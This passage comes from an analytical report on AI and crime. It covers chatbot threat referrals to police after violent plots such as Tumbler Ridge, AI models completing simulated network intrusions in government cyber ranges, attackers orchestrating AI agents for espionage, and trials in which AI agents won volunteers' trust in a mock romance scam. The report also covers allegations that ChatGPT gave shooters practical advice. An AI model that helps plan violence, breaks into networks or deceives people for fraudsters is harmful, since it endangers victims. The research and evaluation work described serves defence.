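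The process worked as intended in at least one case. In March 2026, a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), OpenAI's automated system detected the threat and the company reported it to the FBI, which led to his arrest. A court sentenced him to eight years' probation, with two years of electronic monitoring (The Asia Business Daily, *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*). We don't know whether the report prevented a murder, since many people who make threats never act on them.

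OpenAI did not warn the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, most of them at a school, and then killed herself. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected her account, staff had reviewed it, and the company had banned it in June 2025. The company did not go to the police then because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account only after her name became public.

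Police who discover a plotter at the talking stage can keep watching, as they did in many of the START cases. OpenAI's ban closed the one account its staff knew was worrying, and nobody with the power to investigate learned of it. The threshold made this likely, because it required an imminent threat and in June the attack was still eight months away. Waiting until an attack is imminent means waiting for the stage at which START's plots were hardest to stop. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, so that a user need not mention a target, means and timing, and that it would refer the same account to police today. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

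OpenAI's reason for not alerting the police is in dispute. Survivors, victims' relatives and the province are suing the company, alleging that its own threat-assessment specialists urged it to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (ABC News, *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing*, 2026). The plaintiffs also claim that the global affairs team overruled such advice, which OpenAI denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that staff were alarmed enough to consider going to the police (recounted in Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026).

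The two sides also disagree about what the chatbot contributed. In a complaint filed on 8 December 2026, the plaintiffs quote chat logs to argue that ChatGPT engaged with her fantasies of mass violence for more than a year and gave her practical advice. OpenAI had asked the courts a day earlier to dismiss the suits. It accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and said that ChatGPT had refused over 1,800 of her prompts and suggested professional help over 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), an account on an AI news site. Both descriptions could be accurate, because ChatGPT could have refused many prompts and answered many others over a year. The refusals help OpenAI's defence of the model, but each refused prompt was also a possible warning.

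She also did not rely on a chatbot alone. American prosecutors have charged an acquaintance with conspiracy to murder. *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports their allegation that the two discussed the attack for months on Discord, a messaging service, and that the acquaintance agreed not to call the police. If they are right, she had the kind of human confidant who often exposes a plotter, but this one kept quiet. It would also be harder to tell how much difference ChatGPT made, because she had another source of advice and encouragement. Nobody can know whether a police visit in the summer of 2025 would have stopped her.

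In another case, reviewers may have misjudged a user after the software flagged him. A woman suing OpenAI in California says the company deactivated her stalker's account for activity related to mass-casualty weapons, and a human safety team restored it the next day. Prosecutors later charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If her account of the review is correct, better automated detection would not have helped.

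Sometimes a third party sees the conversation first. In 2025 a 13-year-old at a school in Deland, Florida, allegedly asked ChatGPT how to kill a friend in class. The school district's monitoring software flagged the question, and police arrested the pupil, according to Gizmodo's *Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT How to Kill His Friend, Police Say*.

In other cases chat records surfaced only after people had died. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 after reviewing logs from an account linked to the man accused of killing two people and wounding six at Florida State University a year earlier. According to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026), the attorney general says ChatGPT gave the accused man significant advice, while OpenAI says its chatbot is "not responsible". The widow of one victim has since sued, as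 Martin (2026) reports in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Prosecutors also cited a suspect's ChatGPT history after the deaths of two University of South Florida students in April 2026, the Associated Press reported. Logs like these can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

### How much companies report

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to a company post summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, and Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that it gave no baseline either, so readers can't tell whether the figure is a rise. It would be more useful to know how many of those users had a real plan and what the police did about them. OpenAI plans to start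 publishing regular safety reports in early 2027.

Police and other agencies can also request records. OpenAI (2026) tells government agencies that it discloses user data only under valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI reports that it received 75 requests for content and ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025, and that it disclosed data in response to one of the ten. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests for the first half of 2026. These requests cover all kinds of investigations, and they are more useful for solving crimes than for discovering plots because someone must already suspect the user.

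Courts and legislatures now face the question of whether a company must report what it knows without being asked. OpenAI argues in the Tumbler Ridge cases that it does not have a duty to warn like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants the law to require AI and social media companies to report conversations about causing harm, which he compares to calling the emergency services after overhearing such talk. This requirement would alert police to more plots while they are still being discussed. Police would also receive reports about many people who were writing fiction, venting or asking for help, and some of those people might stop confiding in a chatbot that had been urging them to see a doctor.

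A reporting duty would cover only systems that a company runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it on their own computer, and then no provider has a record of the conversation. A plotter who did this would give up the most capable commercial systems, but he could ask his questions without telling anyone.

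## Which steps of a cyberattack held attackers back, and which can AI now do?

Almost all the work in a cyberattack happens at a computer. A car thief needs somewhere to hide the car, but an intruder in a company's network mainly needs knowledge and time, and AI agents can supply both. If AI removes the practical obstacles to any kind of crime, it should do so first for cyberattacks. Researchers have also tested AI on individual stages of a cyberattack, which is harder to do for a crime like murder.

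### The attack chain

Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, divided a typical intrusion into seven stages. An attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares malicious software or some other means of attack (weaponization), gets it to the target (delivery) and uses a weakness there to make it work (exploitation). The attacker then sets up lasting access (installation), directs the compromised machines from outside (command and control), and finally steals, spies or destroys (actions on objectives). Security specialists use this attack chain to find points where they can stop an attack, much as Cornish used his scenes to find points where a crime could be prevented.

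The seven-stage chain is about as general as Cornish's universal script. For more detail, defenders use ATT&CK, a catalogue of real attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It separates tactics, which are an attacker's aims at a given point, from techniques, which are the ways of achieving them. On Cornish's axle of cubes, each tactic would be a cube and each technique one of its faces. One of the 14 tactics is lateral movement, which means getting from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. The machine an intruder reaches first is seldom the one he wants, but the chain has no separate stage for this movement.

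Defenders built both schemes largely from intrusions they had investigated, so, like crime scripts, the schemes leave out people who gave up early. They also cover little of what happens after an attack. A thief who has stolen a company's data still needs a buyer, or a victim willing to pay and a way to move the money. A crime script would treat those steps as separate scenes.

### Why attackers left most insecure systems alone

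Before AI agents, insecure systems far outnumbered attacks on them. Many internet users had poor passwords and careless habits, yet most came to no harm in a given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, argues that this was because someone who attacks people in bulk can't afford to study each of them. Knowing the name of a person's dog might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost more than the accounts were worth.

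An attack of this kind has to pay on average, over all the targets and not only the easy ones. Written as an inequality, that means:

p × G > C

Here C is the cost of attacking one target, p is the chance of success and G is the average gain from a success. Many easy victims were safe because an attacker could not identify them in advance and would have had to spend C on every difficult target too.

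Even attackers who could identify easy victims ran short of time. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes the 2016 theft of Uber's data. Two criminals paid a programmer to write a script that tested leaked passwords, and it gave them more than 100,000 working logins to companies' private code. They ranked the companies by the popularity of their websites, and Uber ranked first. They had used only one other login by the time police arrested them. They had fully automated an early step of the attack, which left them with far more logins than two people could use.

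AI agents reduce C, and they can also do some of the work that comes after the login. Sanabria describes research by NorForge, a consultancy, on criminals who used a freely available agent program to break into companies. Some typed little more than a request for credit cards or cryptocurrency, and sometimes that was enough. The agent failed about 90% of the time, but each target cost only $4.17, or about $50 per successful break-in. The criminals would cover that cost if an average success brought in more than $50.

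If they had instead hired a programmer for $400 a day, who spent a day on each target and failed equally often, they would have needed about $4,800 from each success to cover the wages. The $400 wage is hypothetical, and the $50 figure leaves out the work of selling what they stole and the risk of prison. NorForge could watch these criminals only because they had forgotten to secure their own systems, so its sample probably leans towards the incompetent, which if anything makes their successes more worrying.

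Most of the weaknesses the agent found were simple ones that companies could have prevented. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects the same pattern nationally. He said the danger comes from old, tolerated vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit at scale, not from newly invented attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which again exploited familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

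If Horne is right, many badly defended organisations owed their safety to a piece of natural friction, the attackers' shortage of time.

### Where the cost of an attack lies

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is that it could sharply reduce the effort and money needed for stages that were once slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* bases its whole method on this argument. For example, an expert may need months to discover a flaw that nobody else knows about, and the expense of such work kept complex attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. If AI does part of the search, more people can afford the attack.

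A high score on a hacking test therefore means little unless we know what the tested skill used to cost attackers. Statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods, and Rodriguez and colleagues at DeepMind propose similarly tracking the price of a basket of typical attacks as AI improves.

To fill the basket, they drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, across more than 20 countries, along with records of other breaches. Many of the attempts they give as examples could pass for office work, such as looking up published vulnerabilities, researching an organisation's staff or making an email more persuasive. From all this they chose seven typical attack chains:

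- phishing, which means tricking people with false messages;
- malicious software, including ransomware;
- flooding a service with traffic until it stops working;
- intercepting communications between two parties;
- two common kinds of attack on websites;
- attacks through flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about.

They then looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as stages that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take for a security expert of median skill at Google, working without AI, to repeat 13 very damaging attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the theft of Equifax's data, both in 2017. The experts estimated the days of work and direct expenses for each stage, and the researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year.

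| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |

The $525,000 in the last row comes almost entirely from one case, the SolarWinds espionage operation of 2020. Without it, the average for that stage drops to $16,500 and its share to 11%.

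On these estimates, the first two stages, before the attacker has delivered anything, account for about 55% of the cost of an average attack. An AI system that made both stages free would still leave the other 45% in place. The saving would vary by type of attack, and would be smaller for large data breaches, where the bottlenecks were spread more evenly across the chain.

Ten colleagues at one company produced these figures, and only one or two of them made the initial estimates for each attack. A bigger limitation is that the figures assume an attacker with the skills of a median security expert at Google, who can do every step given enough days. They don't cover someone who can't write malicious software at all. AI might make a stage that was impossible for that person easy, which would be a bigger change than any of these percentages.

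The estimates also leave out the risk of detection, which is part of friction. The installation and command-and-control stages seem to take little effort, but during them the attacker is inside the victim's network, where a defender may notice the intrusion. So either stage could be a good place to stop an attack, even where it isn't what holds attackers back.

### What AI could do in 2025

Rodriguez and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model on 50 unpublished hacking tasks from the security company Pattern Labs. It solved 11 of them: both trivial tasks, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones.

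The model succeeded on 40% of tasks about avoiding detection and 30% of those about writing malicious software, but only 11% of reconnaissance tasks and 6% of tasks about exploiting vulnerabilities. It made simple mistakes in its commands, fell back on generic strategies, and got stuck trying small variations of something that had already failed. The researchers allowed it only 30 commands per task, which probably lowered its scores. They judged that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale, and that this model could not give them breakthrough abilities.

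That result is now only of historical interest. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular (the new name of Pattern Labs), gives results for a 2026 OpenAI model in similar areas of skill. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short tasks at least once. This score isn't directly comparable with 11 of 50, because the tasks are different and counting a task as solved after a single success is generous, but the gap is very wide.

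Irregular also set harder challenges that involved finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, work that can take a human expert months. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63% of the time at the easy level, 30% at the medium level and 39% at the hard level. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded 14%, 15% and 17% of the time at the same levels. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "elite".

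### Whole attacks, from April to December 2026

Short tasks test one skill at a time, but an intruder has to complete dozens of steps in sequence, and failing at one may end the attack. To test whether AI models can carry out the whole sequence, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack safely.

AISI's first range, The Last Ones, is a small company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. It did not finish a second range, Cooling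 Tower, which is modelled on industrial control systems.

These networks were easy targets in some respects, because nobody was defending them and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, once someone had given it access.

The results improved quickly. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

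Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, mentions one of the arguments that Anthropic exaggerated how dangerous Mythos Preview was, which is that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. That makes Mythos Preview less exceptional, but it gives little reason to worry less, because it also means that two companies had models with this ability.

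AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route to the goal, so a model had to find a way in that the designers had not put there.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault.

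*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At the salary Rodriguez and colleagues assumed, $168 would buy about 40 minutes of an expert's time.

AISI gave the models only an objective. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Much of this work corresponds to weaponization, the stage that took the largest average share of resources in Google's survey.

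### How much the ranges leave out

The tests on Zero Energy removed several obstacles that a real attacker might meet. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the measures that block or limit harmful requests, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with the same models. (Later sections deal with how well such safeguards work.)

The network's machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to them. Zero Energy therefore tested whether an attack would fail on its own, but provided very little evidence about whether defenders would have foiled it. Outsiders foiled most of the terrorist plots in the START data, so this is a large omission, although companies vary enormously in how closely they watch their networks.

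A configuration error also gave the models more access than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, and so could skip some early steps of the attack. The network was small, used no cloud services and had no employees, so AISI could not use it to test whether the models could deceive staff to get in, or whether staff would notice that something was wrong. AISI had also turned off one built-in Windows protection for technical reasons, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

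Other conditions probably held the models back. Zorz reports that AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could each improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which may be the more common use.

These caveats make it less likely that the same models would succeed every time against a well-guarded company, but they don't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on the same range. The newer models evidently have some ability that it lacked.

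Agents have done worse in other tests. In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) gave agents a foothold in a test network at Canada's National Research Council and tested only lateral movement and the steps around it. Some agents worked entirely alone, some drew up their own plan first, and some followed an expert's plan. Agents did best with the expert's plan, but they often failed in all three conditions, mostly because of malformed commands, unstable environments and mistakes with login details.

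Gemini 2.0 Flash made some of the same mistakes a year earlier. The contrast with Zero Energy may come from the models, the software that connected them to the network, or the network itself. The advantage of an expert's plan also fits Schneier's remark that these systems still do better when skilled people use them.

### What attackers have asked AI to do

The companies that run AI models have some evidence of which steps attackers actually hand over to AI, which capability tests can't show. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's actions to MITRE's catalogue, producing 13,873 observations.

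Most of the 832 accounts used Anthropic's model, Claude, to prepare for attacks. Of these accounts, 574 (69%) sought help developing tools, mainly malicious software, and 84% sought help avoiding detection. Only 54 (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

The 6.5% could be low for several reasons. The most obvious is that AI was useful for preparation and much less useful inside a network. But many people who prepare an attack never get into a network, so fewer of them need help moving around one, and the figure would be low even if Claude were equally good at every stage. Attackers also may not have trusted a model with delicate work where one clumsy action might expose them.

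Between the first and second six months of the year, the use of Claude to identify accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) presents this as a move towards the later stages of an attack. Guru and colleagues call the shift subtle, and the most common techniques stayed much the same.

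They found a larger change in their risk scores. They scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

The score is a sum, so an account can score highly for dangerous software that its owner never used. Guru and colleagues designed it this way so that Anthropic would notice such cases early, and they say that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. They also accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. If Anthropic's investigators got better at finding serious attackers, the share of serious attackers among banned accounts would grow even if their number stayed the same. The rise is therefore good evidence about what Anthropic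 was finding, but weaker evidence about attackers in general.

Anthropic also compared users by skill. The least skilled used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues point out that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have suggested a well-funded and experienced team. This partly supports Schneier's argument that AI separates ability from skill, but a novice who gets help with 16 techniques hasn't necessarily made any of them work.

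### The espionage campaign of November 2025

Counting techniques also doesn't identify the most dangerous user Anthropic had seen. In November 2025, the company disclosed that it had disrupted a state-sponsored espionage operation that used its coding agent against targets around the world. The attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure organisations in several countries, and Guru and colleagues later gave them the maximum score of 100. Yet the attackers used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more.

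The operation stood out for its orchestration. The spies built software around the model that let it carry out one stage, check the result, decide what to do next and continue, with people stepping in only at a few key moments. Most users instead asked the model for a piece of work, such as a program, and then used it themselves. MITRE's catalogue lists the individual things attackers do, not who or what decides their order, so it has no entry for orchestration. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add it.

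Orchestration matters because attackers can lack the time to use the access they already have, and better tools for single steps don't solve that. The men who robbed Uber had 100,000 working logins and could follow up only a handful. A faster way to test passwords would have given them more logins they had no time to use, but an agent that could go on from login to theft could have worked through the list.

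Building such orchestration software took skill in 2025, and the people who did it had a state's backing. By October 2026, the careless criminals whom NorForge observed were using a ready-made agent program that anyone could download, just as the script kiddies of the 1990s used attack tools they hadn't written. The criminals were far less successful than the spies, and their targets were much easier.

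Anthropic's figures can't show how common this has become. Its researchers could study only accounts the company had caught, and they chose those with enough detail to map. Detailed records probably come from heavier or more persistent users, so the percentages may not hold even for all the accounts Anthropic banned. The figures also exclude attackers who used another company's model or ran an open-weight model on their own machines. The NCSC mentions cheap open models as one of the main reasons for the recent rise in attacks.

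The study ended in March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The 6.5% of banned accounts that asked for help with moving through a network were using models that had never completed even AISI's first range.

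## Where do online frauds break down, and what does AI change?

Unlike an intruder in a company's network, who deals mostly with machines, a fraudster has to persuade a person and then get that person's money to somewhere he can spend it. *Examining emerging fraud facilitated by the internet through crime scripts* (Leclerc and Morgenthaler, 2023), a review for the Australian Institute of Criminology, compared 19 studies of how offenders carry out such crimes, from phishing and romance scams to ransomware, which isn't strictly fraud. Three elements recurred: offenders talk to the victim; they recruit "enablers", people outside the core group who supply a skill or service; and they use money mules, who let stolen money pass through their own bank accounts so that the police can't easily follow it to the group.

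Many of the 19 studies described only a few steps of the crime, so these elements are a rough outline rather than a full script. The reviewers searched for studies at the end of 2021 and added only two later ones. Their outline is therefore a useful baseline for fraud before chatbots could hold a long conversation.

### How many people a fraud takes

Leclerc and Morgenthaler summarise a more detailed script for phishing, drawn from Dutch court cases. A group forms, then obtains websites, messages and forged documents. It recruits mules, contacts victims and steals their details. Someone posing as a bank employee then usually phones the victim to get the code that authorises a transfer. Other people withdraw the cash, or buy goods and resell them. In another version, the group gets victims' bank cards and doesn't need mules. The deceptive message that most people associate with phishing is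 a small part of either version.

*Organized Financial Cybercrime* (Leukfeldt, Kruisbergen and colleagues, 2020) describes three layers of people in groups that commit financial cybercrime. A few core members, who have often worked together for years, plan the crimes. Below them are facilitators, such as a programmer who sells malicious software to anyone or a bank employee who passes customers' details to one particular group. Money mules are at the bottom. *Recruiting co-offenders for financial cybercrime* (Bekkers, Leukfeldt and Kleemans, 2024) found the same layers in 15 closed Dutch police investigations. The groups approached recruits in person and on Telegram and Snapchat. They paid some recruits and manipulated or possibly threatened others.

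People who commit crimes over the internet still rely on friends and neighbours. In *Cybercriminal networks*, Leukfeldt (2016) reconstructed 40 networks in the Netherlands, Germany, England and America and found that real-world ties were still important. One likely reason is trust, since a stranger on a criminal forum might be a cheat or a police officer. In 2017 the Dutch police secretly ran an entire online black market, Hansa.

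Relying on helpers makes online fraud harder, because each one must be paid and could give the group away. An AI system could build the website or make the phone calls without taking a share of the proceeds. Money mules are harder to replace, because they supply bank accounts in real people's names.

Most of this evidence comes from police files and court records, which may overstate how many people a fraud needs. Fraudsters who work alone have no accomplices to give them away, so they are probably less likely to appear in these records.

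### The cost of talking to the wrong people

A fraudster also puts work into people who never pay. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) analysed this problem for emails that promise a share of a hidden fortune. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but the fraudster has to correspond at length with everyone who replies, and most of them eventually realise it is a scam.

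As with other attacks in bulk, the few successes have to pay for the failures. If d is the share of people who would pay in the end, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of a conversation with someone who doesn't pay, then d × G has to exceed (1 − d) × C. Talking to everyone is therefore profitable only if:

d > C / (G + C)

If one person in 100 would pay, the fraud is profitable only if the gain from that person is more than 99 times the cost of a wasted conversation.

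To see how this affects the choice of email, suppose a gang clears $2,000 from each person who pays and spends $30 of labour on each person who replies but doesn't pay. A plausible email would bring 1,000 replies, five of them from people who will pay, while an absurd one would bring 200 replies, four of them from people who will pay.

| Cost of a wasted conversation | Plausible email (1,000 replies, 5 pay) | Absurd email (200 replies, 4 pay) |
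|---|---|---|
| $30, with human labour | Loss of $19,850 | Profit of $2,120 |
| 10 cents, with AI | Profit of $9,900 | Profit of $7,980 |

If the gang relies on human labour, it does better with the absurd email, which loses it one victim but spares it 799 useless conversations. This is Herley's answer to the question in his title. On a website that catalogues scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named other West African countries. People who find such a story ridiculous delete the email before the scammer has spent any time on them, so those who reply are the most gullible.

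If conversation costs almost nothing, the gang should switch to the plausible email. At $30 per conversation, it needed about one payer in every 68 replies to break even, and at 10 cents it needs only one in 20,000. The switch would put slightly more cautious people at risk. Scammers used to deter them on purpose because most of them were a waste of time.

That prediction comes from Herley's simple model, which assumes a single attacker. In practice, many gangs would cut their costs at once and compete for the same victims, who might also become warier. The model also suggests that scambaiting, in which volunteers pretend to fall for scams to waste scammers' time, will become less effective. Herley calculated that when likely victims become ten times rarer, an attacker may find 1,000 times fewer of them. Enough convincing time-wasters could therefore, in principle, make a scam unprofitable,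 but wasting an AI system's time costs its owner very little.

### Scam compounds

Some crime syndicates have used forced labor to hold conversations cheaply and on a large scale without AI. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks or months, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Syndicates often run these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to write the messages.

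For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 scam insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and the rest included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 people, 87% found victims and won their trust (the "hook" and "line" stages). The other 13% managed the operation, ran its technology, laundered the money and handled the "sinker" stage, in which senior staff press the victim to invest.

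The workers asked targets early on about their jobs, families and investments, and dropped anyone who seemed poor or suspicious. This served the same purpose as the absurd email, since even forced labour was too expensive to use on everyone when the syndicates had to house and feed the workers and secure protection from local authorities. Compounds are also large enough for the police to find and raid, and people who get out can describe them, as many of the 145 did. An automated operation would leave far fewer witnesses.

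The compounds had begun using AI by late 2024. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed after that point said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish their writing and draft replies from the chat history. None described a compound that had automated the whole scam, or even the whole trust-building stage. They said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked people were still cheaper than access to the models. So far AI had mostly made forced workers more productive. Gressel and colleagues expected compounds to shift from forced workers towards AI as AI prices fell and police pressure on the compounds grew.

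### Can AI write the first message?

Researchers have tested the opening message of a fraud more than any other part. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) measured how many human subjects clicked the link in personalised phishing emails. Emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself got 54% of recipients to click, the same share as emails by human experts. The rate was 56% for AI emails made with some human help and 12% for a control group of emails. The AI system also took much less time than the experts.

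Most fraudsters are not experts, so novices may be a fairer comparison. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) asked 25 people to judge text messages tailored to them. They said they would probably click on 28.0% of those written by GPT-4 and 21.3% of those written by student novices. The pilot was too small to show that the difference is real, and people may not act as they say they would. The topic of a message mattered more than who wrote it, since people were about twice as likely to fall for messages about jobs as for messages about hobbies.

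Frauds can also fail after the recipient clicks. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested phishing emails inside a large organisation. The 702 human-written emails led to 71 clicks, but only 25 recipients then entered their data. AI-written emails did about as well overall.

These experiments date from 2024, so they are a low estimate of what current models can write. They consistently found that AI could already match human writers at this step, but that adds little if poor writing was never what held fraudsters back. Price matters more here than quality, and the emails criminals actually send provide some evidence of this. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) sampled 6,000 emails from a large database of reported phishing and compared the more targeted ones with emails that AI models had written from people's public social media posts. The real emails scored 8.6% for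 personalisation, and the AI-written ones scored over 90%.

Before AI, anyone could personalise an email by reading the target's posts, but it took time, and few criminals seem to have thought it worthwhile. This fits Florêncio and Herley's argument about the cost of finding out a million dogs' names. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a database of reported emails probably misses the most convincing ones, whose recipients never noticed anything to report. The comparison also covers only the emails' quality, not how many people they fooled.

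### A week of conversation

Romance-baiting depends on keeping up a relationship, so researchers can't test it with a single email. Gressel and colleagues instead ran a trial of the trust-building stage. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, volunteers spent at least 15 minutes a day texting with each of two partners. One partner was a person and the other, unknown to the volunteers, was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners followed an agenda based on real scams but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform.

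Of the 22 people who finished, ten (46%) did what the AI agent asked and four (18%) did what the human asked. Participants reported significantly more trust in the AI agent (p = 0.007) and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. Several described it as a very good listener. When it forgot a volunteer's name, the volunteer accepted a simple apology.

The human partners were beginners, though, with six hours of training, and they did the work as part of their normal jobs. A real scammer may have months of practice and be threatened with beatings. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have preferred one of the apps. Because the volunteers had agreed to chat every day, the trial couldn't show whether an AI agent would keep a stranger's interest after an unsolicited message, the stage at which many targets drop out.

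After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI agent, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so there must have been noticeable clues, but the volunteers had no reason to act on them until someone told them to look. A victim of a real scam also has no reason to look for clues, and has no human partner for comparison.

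The trial is too small to establish that AI is better than people at winning trust, but it makes it hard to argue that this stage needs a human. The models it used are also now well over a year old. A syndicate with 87% of its staff on such work would benefit from an AI agent that was only as good as a person, if it were cheaper.

### Asking a model for help with fraud

A different kind of test suggests a much smaller effect. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a criminal could learn by asking an AI model questions. The researchers work at AISI, which also built the cyber ranges. With police and policy experts, they developed questions about romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation, in which a fraudster poses as an executive to get an employee to transfer money.

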